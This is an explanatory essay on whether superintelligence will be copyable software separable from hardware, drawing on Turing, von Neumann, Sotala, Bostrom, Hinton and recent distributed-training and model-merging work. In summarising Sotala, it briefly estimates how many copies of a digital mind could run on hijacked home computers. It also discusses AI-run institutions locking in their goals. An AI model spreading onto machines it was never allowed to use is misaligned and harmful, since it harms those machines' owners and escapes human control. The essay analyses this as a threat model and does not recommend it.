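# Whether Software Separable from Hardware Is a Sound Model for Future Superintelligence

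## What does it mean for software to be separate from hardware?

Software is the instructions and data that a computer runs, and hardware is the physical machine that runs them. On nearly every computer in use today the two are separate, in the sense that stored symbols determine what the machine does, and the same symbols produce the same behaviour on any other suitable machine. For example, the owner of a word processor can delete it, reinstall it, or move it to a new laptop and find it unchanged.

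Most predictions about superintelligence (an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks) carry this arrangement over to the future, describing a program that someone could copy, move, read and edit apart from the machine it runs on. That may well turn out to be right. But the arrangement is a specific engineering design with its own history, and the word "separate" covers several properties, some of which a system can have without the others.

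### One machine that imitates the others

In 1936 the Cambridge mathematician Alan Turing described a family of imaginary machines that read and write symbols on a tape, one square at a time. Each has a fixed table of rules for one job. One of the simplest prints alternating 0s and 1s forever, and needs four rules. Under the first rule, if the machine is in state 1 and on a blank square, it prints 0, moves right, and goes to state 2.

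Turing then wrote the table in symbols. In his code, a 3 followed by 1s stands for a state (31 for state 1, 311 for state 2), a 3 followed by 2s stands for a symbol (32 for "0", and a bare 3 for a blank), a 5 means "move right" and a 7 ends the rule. The opening rule becomes 3133253117, and the whole machine becomes a single 47-digit number. This kind of description can be written on a tape, and Turing designed a universal machine to read it. Given another machine's description, the universal machine repeatedly looks up the rule that fits that machine's current state and symbol and carries it out, so it produces whatever the other machine would have produced. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Modern History of Computing*, this is the principle of the modern computer, which stores its program in memory as symbols that it can also operate on and change.

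Fourteen years later, *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) described real computers in similar terms. In the machine, a single store replaces both the book of rules and the paper that a human clerk uses to do sums. An instruction to add the number in position 6809 to the number in position 4302 might be stored as 6809430217, where the final 17 stands for the operation. Like any other number in the store, it is ten digits long, and nothing about the digits marks it as an instruction.

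The same paper gives a simple argument for universality. Its example is a wheel that clicks round through three positions, with a lever that can stop it and a lamp that lights at one position. A short table lists the next position for each current position and lever setting, and shows when the lamp is on. A computer that stores the table can work out what the wheel will do, and so stand in for it. Turing claims that this works for any discrete-state machine, meaning one that jumps between clearly different states, provided that the computer has enough storage and runs fast enough. The same computer can then do a new job if it is given a new program.

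Universality guarantees that one machine can produce the same answers as another, but not that it will do so as quickly or with as little energy. A machine that imitates another step by step can be far slower than the original.

The argument also doesn't depend on what the computer is made of. In the nineteenth century, Charles Babbage planned his Analytical Engine as a purely mechanical computer, with wheels and cards for storage, but he never finished it. Turing used it to argue against what he called a superstition, the idea that electricity must be important because brains and modern computers both use it. All digital computers are in a sense equivalent, so Babbage's engine could have done the same work as the Manchester machine of Turing's day, but about a hundred times more slowly.

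### From rewiring to loading

The first large electronic computers, such as the British Colossus (1944) and the American ENIAC (1945), had to be physically changed for each new task. *Alan Turing*, by Copeland and Proudfoot, describes how people re-routed cables by hand and set switches. On 21 June 1948, a small experimental computer at Manchester, nicknamed Baby, became the first to run a program held electronically in its own memory. *You've come a long way, Baby* (Webb, 2013) notes that some people call this the "birth of software".

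In *Philosophy of Computer Science*, Rapaport distinguishes software from hardware by what a universal machine can alter. The machine can alter its program, because the program is on the same tape that the machine prints on, but it cannot alter its hardware, which is the built-in cycle of fetching an instruction and carrying it out.

Haigh (2013), a historian of computing, warns that nobody ever properly defined the "stored program concept", and separates three aspects that the phrase combines. The separation of software from hardware is a relation between a set of symbols and every machine that can run them. It does not require a "von Neumann architecture". That term, named after the mathematician John von Neumann, often refers to a layout in which memory and processor are different units with data travelling between them. *Preliminary discussion of the logical design of an electronic computing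 instrument*, by Burks, Goldstine and von Neumann, describes a machine with separate "organs" for arithmetic, memory and control, but that division is inside the hardware. Turing's 1945 design for an Automatic Computing Engine and von Neumann's EDVAC were both stored-program computers, yet the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes them as fundamentally different, because Turing's design distributed its processing while EDVAC had a centralised structure. If engineers merged memory and processor into one unit that still handled digital symbols reliably, its programs would be as easy to copy as before.

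### Why digital copies are exact

A digital device represents information with a finite set of distinct states and restores them to their exact values at each step. An analog device uses continuous physical quantities, such as voltages, so noise and variation in them affect the result. Turing conceded that, strictly speaking, no machine is digital, because everything moves continuously. A light switch, for example, passes through intermediate positions between off and on. For most purposes these positions can be ignored, and digital engineering is largely the work of ensuring that ignoring them is safe.

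In his 1948 lecture *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, von Neumann used multiplication to explain the difference between analog and digital machines. An analog machine's answer is always the product plus a small, unknown amount of noise. In the mechanical devices of the time, the noise in each step was about one part in 10,000 or 100,000, and in electrical ones it was rarely much below one part in 100. A digital machine's components are imprecise too, but as long as each stays within its tolerance, the machine gets all twenty digits right when it multiplies two ten-digit numbers.

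Digital machines make one kind of error in normal operation, called round-off error. For example, the product of two ten-digit numbers can have twenty digits, and a machine built for ten has to drop the last ten. Von Neumann pointed out that this error is completely determined in every instance. Unlike noise, it therefore repeats exactly when a program is copied to another machine with the same rounding rule.

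Parts also fail or drift outside their tolerance, and designers need some way to pull a wrong symbol back. The simplest is a vote. Suppose a machine stores a bit (a single 0 or 1) three times, and each copy is wrong with probability p, independently of the others. The majority is wrong only if at least two copies are. Exactly two are wrong with probability 3p²(1 − p), and all three with probability p³, so the vote fails with probability

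3p² − 2p³.

For p = 0.01, this comes to 0.0003 − 0.000002 = 0.000298, or about 3 in 10,000, compared with 1 in 100 for a single copy. With nine copies, a majority vote within each group of three, followed by a vote among the three results, lowers the probability to about 3 in 10 million.

The formula comes from von Neumann's *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (1952), which also shows what happens when the vote is repeated. With a perfect voter, any error rate below one half shrinks towards zero, and any rate above one half grows towards one, so zero and one are stable points. A voltage that may take any value has no stable points, so if noise shifts it from 0.500 to 0.503, nothing in the device identifies 0.503 as an error.

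Voting components can also make errors, and von Neumann analysed this case. If a voting component errs with probability e, voting can control errors only when e is below one sixth, and for small e the error rate then settles slightly above e. His proof for whole circuits required e to be below 0.73 per cent, and its construction roughly tripled the number of components for each extra step in the longest chain. He called that impractical and turned to a scheme that carries each signal on a bundle of many lines. Memory chips today generally use codes that need fewer extra bits than triplicate storage. Like triplicate storage, these codes restore each symbol before errors accumulate, which is why the millionth copy of a file can match the original bit for bit.

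### Where neural networks fit

Most of today's AI consists of neural networks. A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of simple arithmetical steps, mostly multiplications and additions, and does not look much like a book of rules. Its weights are the learned numbers that determine how it responds. Programmers write the code for the arithmetic but do not choose the weights. They start with random values and train the network on examples. For each example, the training program measures how far the network's output is from the desired one, then shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. After a huge number of these steps, the developers usually freeze the weights and use the same ones for every user.

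Weights make up most of a network's software. A network with 70 billion weights, at two bytes each, fills 140 gigabytes, while the code needed to run it can fit in a few thousand lines. The weights are still stored symbols, and a computer can copy them like any other data. Turing wanted to allow for a machine of this sort, one that works even though its builders cannot satisfactorily describe how, because their method was largely experimental.

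In 2015 a programmer on an internet forum asked whether anyone had argued that existing computing paradigms are suitable for AI at all, and whether computing did not first need to become much more imaginative. The programmer's examples of these paradigms were the separation of software from hardware, algorithms that run from top to bottom, and programs typed out as text. Someone correctly replied that modern AI programs are relatively short and learn most of their content from millions of examples. This answers the worry about typed text but not the one about software and hardware, because a trained network is as separate from its hardware as a typed program is.

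### Five properties under one word

The separation of software from hardware combines five properties. The differential analyser, an analog computer, is a convenient test case because it has only some of them. Vannevar Bush built it at MIT in 1931 out of wheels and discs whose rotations represented the quantities in an equation. Others soon built copies, including ones at Cambridge and Manchester that used Meccano, a toy construction kit. Bush and his colleagues later replaced the mechanical parts with electromechanical and then electronic ones.

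| Property | Meaning | The differential analyser |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple realisability | Physically different systems can carry out the same function | Holds: mechanical, Meccano and electronic versions did the same kind of work |
| Portability | People can move a working system to other available hardware at small cost | Mostly fails: each new job on Bush's mechanical version took a skilled mechanic with a lead hammer |
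| Exact copying | People can make any number of identical copies cheaply | Fails: every machine adds its own noise |
| Readability | People can read out and edit the complete internal state | Partly holds: the connections are in plain view, but nobody can measure a shaft's angle exactly |
| Separate progress | Hardware and software can improve independently, so a forecast can count them as two inputs | Partly holds: better integrators helped with old equations, but users had to recast each problem to suit the machine |

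Some of these verdicts are arguable. The clear result is that multiple realisability can hold where exact copying fails, so an argument that "the same function could run on something else" does not show that anyone could duplicate a working system. (Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, uses the name "mortal computation" for the extreme case, in which learned knowledge belongs to one device and disappears with it.)

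Two of the properties are easy to misunderstand. Software is readable if its numbers can be accessed, even if nobody understands them. An engineer can print every weight in a network and still have no idea why it gave a certain answer. Separate progress concerns whole industries over years, so it could fail even for programs that can be copied perfectly, for instance if new algorithms only worked well on chips designed around them.

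The phrase "discrete software" is also ambiguous. It can mean software made of digital symbols, or a program distinct enough from its surroundings that one could point to it as the AI. An online service that runs on thousands of computers and draws on databases that change by the minute is entirely digital but has no obvious boundary. A differential analyser is a bounded machine in one room, but it uses no digital symbols.

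### Three levels at which computing can change

A new "computing paradigm" can mean a new algorithm, a new machine architecture or a new physical principle. *Neural Hardware for the Language of Thought* (Piccinini, 2025), a paper about whether brains process language-like symbols, makes a similar distinction. Algorithms run on an architecture, such as a processor with a memory, and hardware, such as a microchip, implements that architecture. Piccinini thinks people have underrated the architecture, perhaps partly because the vision scientist David Marr left it out of his influential levels of analysis.

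A computer can run a new algorithm without any change to its hardware. One of Turing's examples of an operation was to multiply 3,540,675,445 by 7,076,345,687. A computer could do this by adding the second number to a running total three and a half billion times, or it could use long multiplication, which takes 100 one-digit multiplications and some addition. Long multiplication takes millions of times fewer steps, and switching to it changes only the table of instructions.

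The rise of neural networks was a change of this sort, so it could happen on existing digital chips. A change in the physical parts does not necessarily affect the software either. Programs remained stored symbols when vacuum tubes replaced relays and when transistors replaced tubes. Exact copying is at risk only if hardware based on a new physical principle omits the step that restores each symbol to its proper value.

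### Whether there is a line at all

The philosopher James Moor argued in "Three Myths of Computer Science" (1978) that the distinction between software and hardware is important in practice but does not separate two fundamentally different kinds of thing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Computer Science* (2013) explains his argument that one can examine any program both symbolically, as coded instructions, and physically, as an arrangement of some medium. Every program has a physical form, even if it is only ink on paper, and some early programs were just patterns of levers. Being abstract rather than physical therefore cannot be what distinguishes software from hardware. Where people draw the line depends on their work. A software developer may count machine code as part of the hardware, while an engineer who builds circuits for a hardwired program may be inclined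 to call many physical parts software.

Peter Suber argued in 1988 that hardware is a kind of software, since every physical object has a pattern and one can always devise a language in which that pattern is an executable program. This definition seems too broad, because if a stone is software, the word no longer helps anyone decide what they can copy. William Duncan's account is more useful. He says a program specifies what counts as correct behaviour for a machine, so when the two disagree, the machine has malfunctioned. *The Bit (and Three Other Abstractions) Define the Borderline* puts the border between software and hardware at the bit, a symbol that hardware physically implements, along with the equally basic notions of sequence, state and transition. Nurbay Irmak considers software an abstract artifact with a beginning and an end. He holds that a program ceases to exist only when every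 copy is gone, its authors are dead and nobody remembers the algorithm. Memory could not preserve a trained network in this way, because nobody can remember 70 billion numbers.

Moor is probably right that the label depends on the purposes of whoever applies it, but the five properties do not depend on the label. *Hardware and Software*, an encyclopedia article, lists malleability as one aspect of the distinction, along with tangibility and functionality, and malleability can be checked. A company could store a network's weights on an ordinary memory chip and also etch them permanently into the circuits of a processor. People can disagree about whether the etched weights are software, but changing a weight on the memory chip takes a fraction of a second, while changing an etched weight requires the company to manufacture a new processor.

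## Why do predictions about superintelligence assume software that can be copied?

Forecasters rarely argue that people will be able to copy a superintelligence. More often, their definitions imply it. Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, defines a digital mind as one that runs on a computer, which includes both artificial general intelligence and "uploads", hypothetical human minds moved into software. A computer can copy whatever it runs, so every digital mind is copyable by definition.

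Assuming that superintelligence will be copyable software may be reasonable, since today's AI runs on computers. But predictions about superintelligence depend on different properties, and some predictions would hold even if nobody could copy it.

### What follows from being a program

The table lists the main advantages in Sotala's survey. The last column, which is not Sotala's, names the property that each one needs.

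| Advantage | Sotala's case for it | Property it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | A mind that runs 10 per cent faster gains more than a month a year | Portability, to move to faster hardware |
| Better algorithms | On one planning benchmark, algorithms improved results about 43,000 times in 15 years, and hardware about 1,000 times | Readability and separate progress |
| Experiments on itself | It could test changes on thousands of copies and delete the failures | Exact copying and readability |
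| Freedom from fatigue | A rested copy of an upload could replace the tired one | Exact copying |
| Numbers | A new copy costs only the hardware to run it | Exact copying and portability |
| Cooperation | Copies with the same goals have no reason to cheat one another | Exact copying |
| Transfer of skills | One mind learns a skill and hands the others the module that contains it | Readability, and a mind that divides into modules |

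Sotala concludes that copying depends on having enough hardware, and that nearly all the other non-hardware advantages depend on minds being easy to modify. Neural networks are much easier to copy than to modify. A company can copy one quickly, but an engineer who wants it to reason better can't find the lines of code to change, and usually has to train it further and test the result. Sotala allows for this, and expects that self-improvement by trial and error would still be possible but slower.

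Sotala's estimate of how many copies of itself a mind could run on hijacked home computers depends heavily on portability. At the time, the largest estimate for such a network was 350,000 machines, and home computers in a volunteer research project averaged about 3.4 billion operations a second. Sotala assumed that future machines would be a hundred times faster and that a mind would need 10 trillion operations a second. That gives 350,000 × 340 billion ÷ 10 trillion, or about 12,000 copies. Each copy would occupy about thirty home computers, so the estimate holds only if a mind still works well when split across machines linked by ordinary internet connections.

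The best-known list of this kind is in Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), which divides the advantages of digital minds into hardware and software. On the hardware side, neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while processors of the time ran at about 2 billion cycles a second. Signals can travel close to the speed of light in a computer, but at most about 120 metres a second in nerves. A computer can also be much larger than a skull. The software advantages include easy editing, duplication, shared memories and copies that share a goal.

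The hardware advantages on Bostrom's list do not depend on software being separable from hardware. An analog electronic brain that nobody could copy would still send signals faster than nerves do, and its builders could make it as large as a warehouse. Proof that superintelligence would be tied to its hardware would therefore answer only about half of Bostrom's case.

### Hanson's copied workers

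The economist Robin Hanson argued, in articles from 1994 and 2008 that Sotala summarises, that cheap copying would push wages down to the cost of the hardware. If a firm could run a copy of a good accountant for $2 an hour while accountants earned $40, it and its rivals would keep adding copies, lowering the wage each time, until it reached $2 and copying was no longer profitable. The copies would be poor individually but would control a great deal of wealth as a group. Hanson imagined billions of them living in the space of one present-day skyscraper.

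The prediction does not require the accountant's mind to be readable, because nobody has to understand it for this to work. The prediction also depends less on exact copying than it seems to. Sotala puts the cost of raising an American child at $216,000 to $252,000, which is at most about $3 an hour over a career of 80,000 working hours. The greater obstacle to adding human workers is time, because each one takes two or three decades to raise and train. If engineers could build analog workers that learned a job from an older machine in a month, their numbers could still grow very fast and wages could still fall far.

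A related argument also depends on making minds quickly, and exact copying is the most obvious way to do that but not the only one. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) discusses mass-produced minds that might have unusually strong moral claims to resources. According to a *Summary of 'Sharing the World With Digital Minds'*, such minds would come to outnumber people because their makers could create them far faster.

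### Goals that never decay

*AGI and Lock-in* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, makes a prediction that requires exact copying. It argues that advanced AI would make it possible to store complex goals digitally, with error correction to keep the record accurate and copies at many sites to protect it from local disasters. An institution run by such AI could then pursue the same goals for millions of years or longer, unless a worldwide catastrophe or someone's deliberate action stopped it.

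The majority vote that von Neumann analysed shows why such long periods are not absurd. Suppose the record is a trillion bits long, each stored copy of a bit has a one-in-a-million chance (p) of flipping in a year, and a machine restores each bit to the majority value once a year. With three copies, the vote on a given bit fails with a probability of about 3p², so the record loses about three bits a year. With five copies, at least three have to flip in the same year, which has a probability of about 10p³, and the chance of losing any bit in a year falls to about 1 in 100,000. With nine copies, the probability for each bit is about 126p⁵, and the chance of losing any bit in a billion years is about 1 in 8 million.

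An analog record benefits much less from this kind of care. If each re-copying adds random noise of 0.1 per cent, the typical error grows with the square root of the number of re-copyings and reaches about 10 per cent after 10,000. Averaging several analog copies would slow the drift, but nothing would restore the original value.

The calculation for digital storage assumes that copies fail independently and that their owners keep replacing worn-out devices. Finnveden points out that error correction does not help if a whole hard drive loses its magnetism. Someone has to keep moving the record to new hardware, so the prediction also depends on the record being portable.

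A more serious difficulty is that a stored record of a goal does nothing unless a system acts on it. Protecting the record might be enough if an AI kept its goals in a separate file, but whatever goals a trained network has are spread through the same weights as the rest of its knowledge, and they may shift if it keeps learning. An institution could store the complete network and periodically restart the old version to judge its successors. This would probably work against gradual drift, but only as long as the successors accepted the old version's judgments, which error correction cannot guarantee.

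### Hinton's argument from sharing

Geoffrey Hinton uses exact copying to explain how machines learn, and therefore why they might overtake people. When he proposed mortal computation in 2022, he contrasted it with ordinary software, whose knowledge he called "immortal" because it "does not die when the hardware dies" (quoted in *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation*, 2024). In the abstract of his May 2023 Cambridge lecture, published as the Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *Two Paths to Intelligence* (2023), he favours digital computation over mortal computation.

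He first argues that digital computers require precise manufacturing and a lot of energy because engineers designed them so that a person could tell them exactly what to do. The precision and energy let the same computation run on physically different machines. A computer that learns what to do might not need this design. It could use low-power analog parts and learn to exploit the quirks of its own hardware, much as a brain does.

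But such a machine can't transfer its weights to another, because they work only with its own quirks. It can pass on what it has learned only by distillation, in which the other machine is trained to imitate its outputs. In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, Hinton describes this process as "slow and painful". Digital machines can do better because thousands of identical copies can train on different data and average the changes to their weights, which gives every copy what each has learned.

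Hinton's other point is that backpropagation, the standard method for working out how to change the weights, is fast because it finds the right direction for every weight at once. The obvious alternative is to nudge one weight, test the network on a few hundred examples, keep the change if it helped, and go on to the next. He told Yascha Mounk, in *Geoffrey Hinton on Artificial Intelligence*, that this would work eventually, but that backpropagation is about a billion times faster for a network with a billion connections.

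A toy network with two weights shows how training adjusts them. The network multiplies its input by the first weight, 3, and then multiplies the result by the second weight, 0.5. For an input of 2, the middle value is 6 and the output is 3, which is 1 too low if the desired output is 4. A small increase in the second weight raises the output by 6 times as much, because the middle value is 6. To find the effect of the first weight, the training program works backwards through the second. A small increase in the first weight raises the middle value by 2 times as much, and multiplying by 0.5 then halves that, so the output rises by the same amount as the weight. The program then shifts each weight in proportion to its effect, say by 0.01 for the first, to 3.01, and by 0.06 for the second, to 0.56. The output rises to 3.37.

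The backward step used the exact values 0.5 and 6, which a digital machine has in memory. On an analog device, a weight set to 0.5 might act as 0.47, and a calculation using 0.5 would then give the wrong correction for every weight before it. Hinton claims that backpropagation scales much better than any learning procedure yet found for analog hardware.

He concludes that large-scale digital computation is "probably far better at acquiring knowledge" than biology and may soon be much more intelligent than people.

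### How much do copies really share?

Hinton put numbers on the difference in a 2025 interview, which appears in Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025). A sentence carries about 100 bits, while copies with a trillion weights can share trillions of bits when they average. Even at one bit per weight, matching a single exchange would take

10¹² ÷ 10² = 10¹⁰,

or ten billion sentences. A person who took in one sentence every five seconds, without sleeping, would need about 1,600 years.

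This comparison overstates how much the copies learn from each other. A copy calculates its trillion changes from its current weights and the text it has just read. The other copies already have the same weights, so they could calculate the same changes if they were sent only the text, at about 100 bits a sentence. The trillion numbers therefore can't contain more new information than the text did. People, meanwhile, can learn more from a sentence than its length suggests, because they fill in so much themselves. For example, a mathematician who hears "try induction" may be able to work out a whole proof.

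Averaging saves work because a thousand copies can read a thousand books at the same time, with each copy reading only one. People cannot do this, and it is an enormous advantage, but it grows with the number of copies rather than the number of weights. According to the abstract on the University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture* page, from June 2025, copies are "millions of times" more efficient than people at sharing information. That is less than a thousandth of the ratio calculated above.

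### Huszár's two objections

Ferenc Huszár, a machine-learning researcher at Cambridge, raised two objections in a blog post in May 2023. One is that many copies help less if each copy learns little from each experience. If a person learns a thousand times as much from an experience as one copy does, it takes a thousand copies just to match that person.

Hinton's figures suggest that the difference could be large. He told Mounk that the biggest models have about a trillion connections and train on trillions of examples, while a person has about a hundred trillion connections and lives for about two billion seconds. A model trained on ten trillion examples has seen 5,000 for every second of a human life. Hinton thinks that backpropagation may suit machines with a lot of experience and few connections, and that the brain, which has little experience and many connections, may use a different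 method. Much of the benefit of copying so far may have been to make up for slow learning.

This objection is now much weaker in fields where a model can produce and check its own experience. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, has a neural network that judges positions and suggests moves. When the program looks ahead and finds that a suggested move keeps leading to defeat, it adjusts the network to make that suggestion less likely. A program can also learn this way in mathematics, by making a conjecture and then trying to prove it. Fortune (2026) reports Hinton's view that language models can learn similarly without new data, by reasoning from their beliefs until they reach a contradiction and then repairing it. In these cases, a slow learner needs more computing time rather than more scarce data, and running more copies on more hardware provides that time.

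The objection is still a good one where experience arrives slowly and nobody can simulate it. A thousand copies could follow a thousand drug trials and pool the results, but if there is only one five-year trial, the other 999 copies have no results to add.

Huszár also objects that failing to find a good analog learning rule proves little about whether one exists. This seems right, because brains learn, so some rule that works in noisy, varied hardware presumably exists. Hinton accepts that nobody knows how the brain works out which connections to strengthen. *Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century* (2026) reports that backpropagation still suits analog hardware poorly, usually needs dedicated circuits there, and suffers from errors because analog devices are not identical. Three more years without a solution are weak evidence for Hinton, since researchers have put far more effort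 into digital methods.

Discovering an analog learning rule as good as backpropagation would answer only half of Hinton's argument. Each machine could then learn well, but its weights would still be fitted to its own parts. *Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century* explains that engineers cannot simply train an analog network once and copy its weights to another device. The machines would still have to teach one another by example. Hinton's case therefore rests mainly on sharing, which engineers have tested extensively.

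### How copies share during training

The standard method is data-parallel training. Many groups of chips hold the same weights, and each group processes a different batch of text and computes its own changes to the weights. The system averages these changes and every group applies the result, so the copies are identical after each step. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), from Google DeepMind and Google Research, notes that the groups exchange a huge amount of data and that a single slow or broken chip can hold up all the others.

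DiLoCo, an earlier method on which the Google work builds, lets the copies drift apart for a while. Each of M copies, or "learners", trains alone for a fixed number of steps. The system then compares each learner's weights with the ones they all started from, and averages the differences:

Δ = (1/M) × Σ (θ_start − θ_m).

Here θ_start is a weight's value at the start of the round and θ_m is its value in learner m at the end. Suppose a weight starts at 0.50 and ends at 0.56 in one of two learners and 0.48 in the other. The differences are −0.06 and +0.02, and their average is −0.02. Subtracting that average moves the shared weight to 0.52. DiLoCo also adds momentum, which carries over some of the movement from earlier rounds and gives much better models than plain averaging.

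A later version, Streaming DiLoCo, spreads out the traffic by exchanging one fragment of the network at a time. In the 2026 version, the learners no longer wait for one another. The researchers divided the network into 24 fragments and exchanged one at each step, in the background. A central program combines whatever the available learners send, and learners that have processed more text count for more. When a learner returns after a long failure, it copies the current weights from another learner, so exact copying is a routine part of training.

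The researchers trained a network with 5 billion weights on a trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). With eight decoupled learners, it averaged 69.8 on text tests and 58.8 on image tests, compared with 70.1 and 58.7 for standard training, and it needed about a hundredth of the bandwidth. They also simulated 1.2 million chips that each failed about once a year, or about one failure every 26 seconds across the system. The decoupled system spent 88 per cent of its time on useful work, compared with 58 per cent for the standard one. The two methods performed about equally in networks of up to 9 billion weights. These networks are far smaller than the leading models, although the decoupled method improved relative to standard training as the networks grew.

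These results support Hinton's main point that copies reading different text can pool what they learn, since eight copies did so with almost no loss. They also confirm that the number of bits exchanged is a poor measure of the knowledge shared, since a hundredth of the traffic produced a model that did equally well on the tests.

The learners do not need identical hardware. In another experiment, the researchers mixed two types of Google chip, which made the slowest learners 18 per cent slower than the fastest, and added further random differences in speed. The resulting model matched one trained by a system that waited for every learner.

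Other work relaxes the requirement further. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (Koneputugodage, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2026) replaces exact agreement with approximate agreement, so learners mix their weights without all reaching the same values. In networks of up to about a billion weights, training progress was comparable to DiLoCo's or closely matched it, and the method coped better with failures. *AutoLoCo* (2026) adjusts when the copies synchronise, and reports 49 exchanges with eight workers instead of DiLoCo's 65. However, its model scored 4.25 points lower on one test of following instructions than a model whose copies had shared at every step, so sharing less often can lower performance.

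### When copies learn apart

All of these systems bring their copies back together soon after separating them. Many descriptions of a digital workforce instead have one copy spend years as a lawyer and another as a chemist before the two combine their skills. The closest existing technique is model merging, in which developers average the weights of models that have had separate further training.

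Merging models by averaging their weights can work when the models share a starting point. *USA* (2026) explains that models trained further from the same starting point tend to stay in one connected region of weight settings where error is low, so a setting between them usually has low error too. This is generally not true of networks that began from different random weights. A neuron that responds to verbs in one may respond to dates in the other, so averaging the two networks produces nonsense.

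Models that share a starting point do not always merge well. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that very different training settings can lead models to separate solutions, whose average has a higher error than either. Results also get worse as developers merge more models with more varied tasks.

*Predicting and Repairing Merge Collapse in Large Language Models* (Lee, Eo and colleagues, 2026) examined 22 merges and found that seven were destructive, meaning that the result was far worse than the model from which the specialists had started. One merge of a mathematics specialist and a programming specialist averaged 49.5 on six tests, compared with 68.0 for the original model. Seven in 22 is not a general failure rate, though. In a separate check of 28 public pairs that included no programming specialist, none came near the danger level.

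That level comes from a score for how much the specialists disagree. Suppose that one specialist has raised a weight by 0.003 and the other has lowered it by 0.001. The average change is 0.001, and the variance of the two changes, which the researchers call interference, is 0.000004. With K models and a merge that applies a fraction c of the average change, the score is

c × √(interference ÷ K).

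For two models and c = 0.5, this comes to about 0.0007. If each specialist had moved three times as far, it would be about 0.0021, above the researchers' danger level of 0.0019. (In practice they average the interference over a large share of the network's weights.) The score exceeded that level for five of the seven destructive merges and none of the harmless ones, so it is useful but misses some failures.

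Lee and colleagues then trained two copies of one small model, one on Japanese web pages and the other on biomedical abstracts, until the copies could no longer be merged by averaging. After a billion tokens each, merging was still harmless. Their disagreement score grew roughly with the square root of the amount of training, so four times as much separate training doubled it. At that rate, merging would have become harmful at about 7.5 billion tokens. Instead of training that long, the researchers trained both copies for up to another billion tokens at five times the learning rate. Each copy got better in its own field, but the merged model scored 35.8, compared with 56.1 for the original model.

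For comparison, the Google network above trained on a trillion tokens. Copies that learned separately at close to that scale would probably drift much too far apart for plain averaging to work, unless they made smaller updates or synchronised during training.

*Learning Not To Interfere* (2026) describes a way for developers to adapt specialist models before merging them. The best merged models scored 102.9 and 104.6 on a scale where the specialists averaged 100. This approach may only extend so far, since work that *USA* cites found that the first few specialists provide most of the benefit.

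Repairing a bad merge afterwards works less well. Lee and colleagues' method keeps only about one in a thousand of the averaged changes. It brought the mathematics and programming merge back up to 67.8, almost exactly the original model's score, but lost much of what the specialists had learned. The repaired model scored 30.2 on a set of hard mathematics problems, against 53.6 for the mathematics specialist, and 51.2 on a programming test, against 59.8 for the programming specialist.

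A company could still make a million exact copies of its lawyer model or its chemist model. To get one system with both sets of skills, it could keep all the data the two had learned from and train a single network on it, but it would have to pay for that learning again. Or it could use distillation, the slow teaching method that Hinton expected analog machines to need.

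## How separable is today's AI from the chips it runs on?

A million copies of a company's lawyer model would have identical weights, but they would not always give identical answers, because chips and the programs running on them can carry out the same arithmetic in different ways.

The differences are small, though, and today's AI is highly separable in most respects. Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model whose weights Meta released in 2024, runs on chips of very different designs. heise online's *AI inference cast in silicon* reports that the model produces about 230 tokens a second on Nvidia's H200, 609 on Groq's chips and 1,936 on those of Cerebras, each of which takes up a whole silicon wafer. With its weights rounded, the model even runs on a Raspberry Pi 5, a small, cheap computer, although very slowly.

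Large models are less portable, mainly because they need so much memory. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion weights, which take up about 671 gigabytes at one byte per weight. An H200 chip has 141 gigabytes of memory. Anyone can copy the file to a big enough hard drive, but running the model at a useful speed takes at least five of these chips.

### Why one model can give different answers

Computers usually do a network's arithmetic in floating point, a form of scientific notation with a fixed number of significant digits. After each addition the computer rounds the result to fit, so the order of the additions can matter:

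(0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ = 0

0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) = 0.1

In the first line, the computer adds 0.1 to a number so large that rounding removes the 0.1. In the second, the large numbers cancel first, so the 0.1 remains.

Less extreme sums have the same problem. Suppose a machine rounds every result to three significant digits and has to add 1230, 4, 4 and 4. If it works from left to right, it gets 1234 each time it adds a 4 and rounds that back to 1230, so the total is 1230. If two processor cores add two numbers each, one gets 1230 and the other gets 8. Their sum is 1238, which rounds to 1240.

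A server running a language model groups requests that arrive at about the same time into a batch and processes them together. In a large batch, there is enough work for each core to do whole sums by itself. In a small batch, some cores would be idle, so the program may split each sum among several cores. The number of people using the service can therefore affect the last digits of the calculation.

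Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, identified variation in how servers batch requests as the main reason language models give inconsistent answers even on their most predictable setting. A server that received exactly the same requests in the same batches would give the same answers, but users can't control what other people send. Many engineers had attributed the inconsistency to chips adding results from their cores as they arrive, in an unpredictable order. Programs that run language models rarely add numbers that way, and a graphics processor (GPU) that repeats the same matrix multiplication a thousand times gets exactly the same result each time.

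To measure the effect, the researchers gave a Qwen model with 235 billion weights the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times, and had it write 1,000 tokens each time. They set it to choose the highest-scoring token at every step, which should remove all randomness. It still produced 80 different texts, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then, in giving Feynman's birthplace, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". The two continuations presumably had nearly equal scores, so a change in the last digits of those scores was enough to reverse their order. The texts could differ more after that, because a model chooses each token based on all the previous ones.

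The researchers fixed the problem by making the program add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. In the part of the network that looks back over earlier text, for example, they fixed the size of each piece of a sum instead of the number of pieces, so a sum of 1,000 items always splits into three pieces of 256 and one of 232. With these changes, all 1,000 texts were identical.

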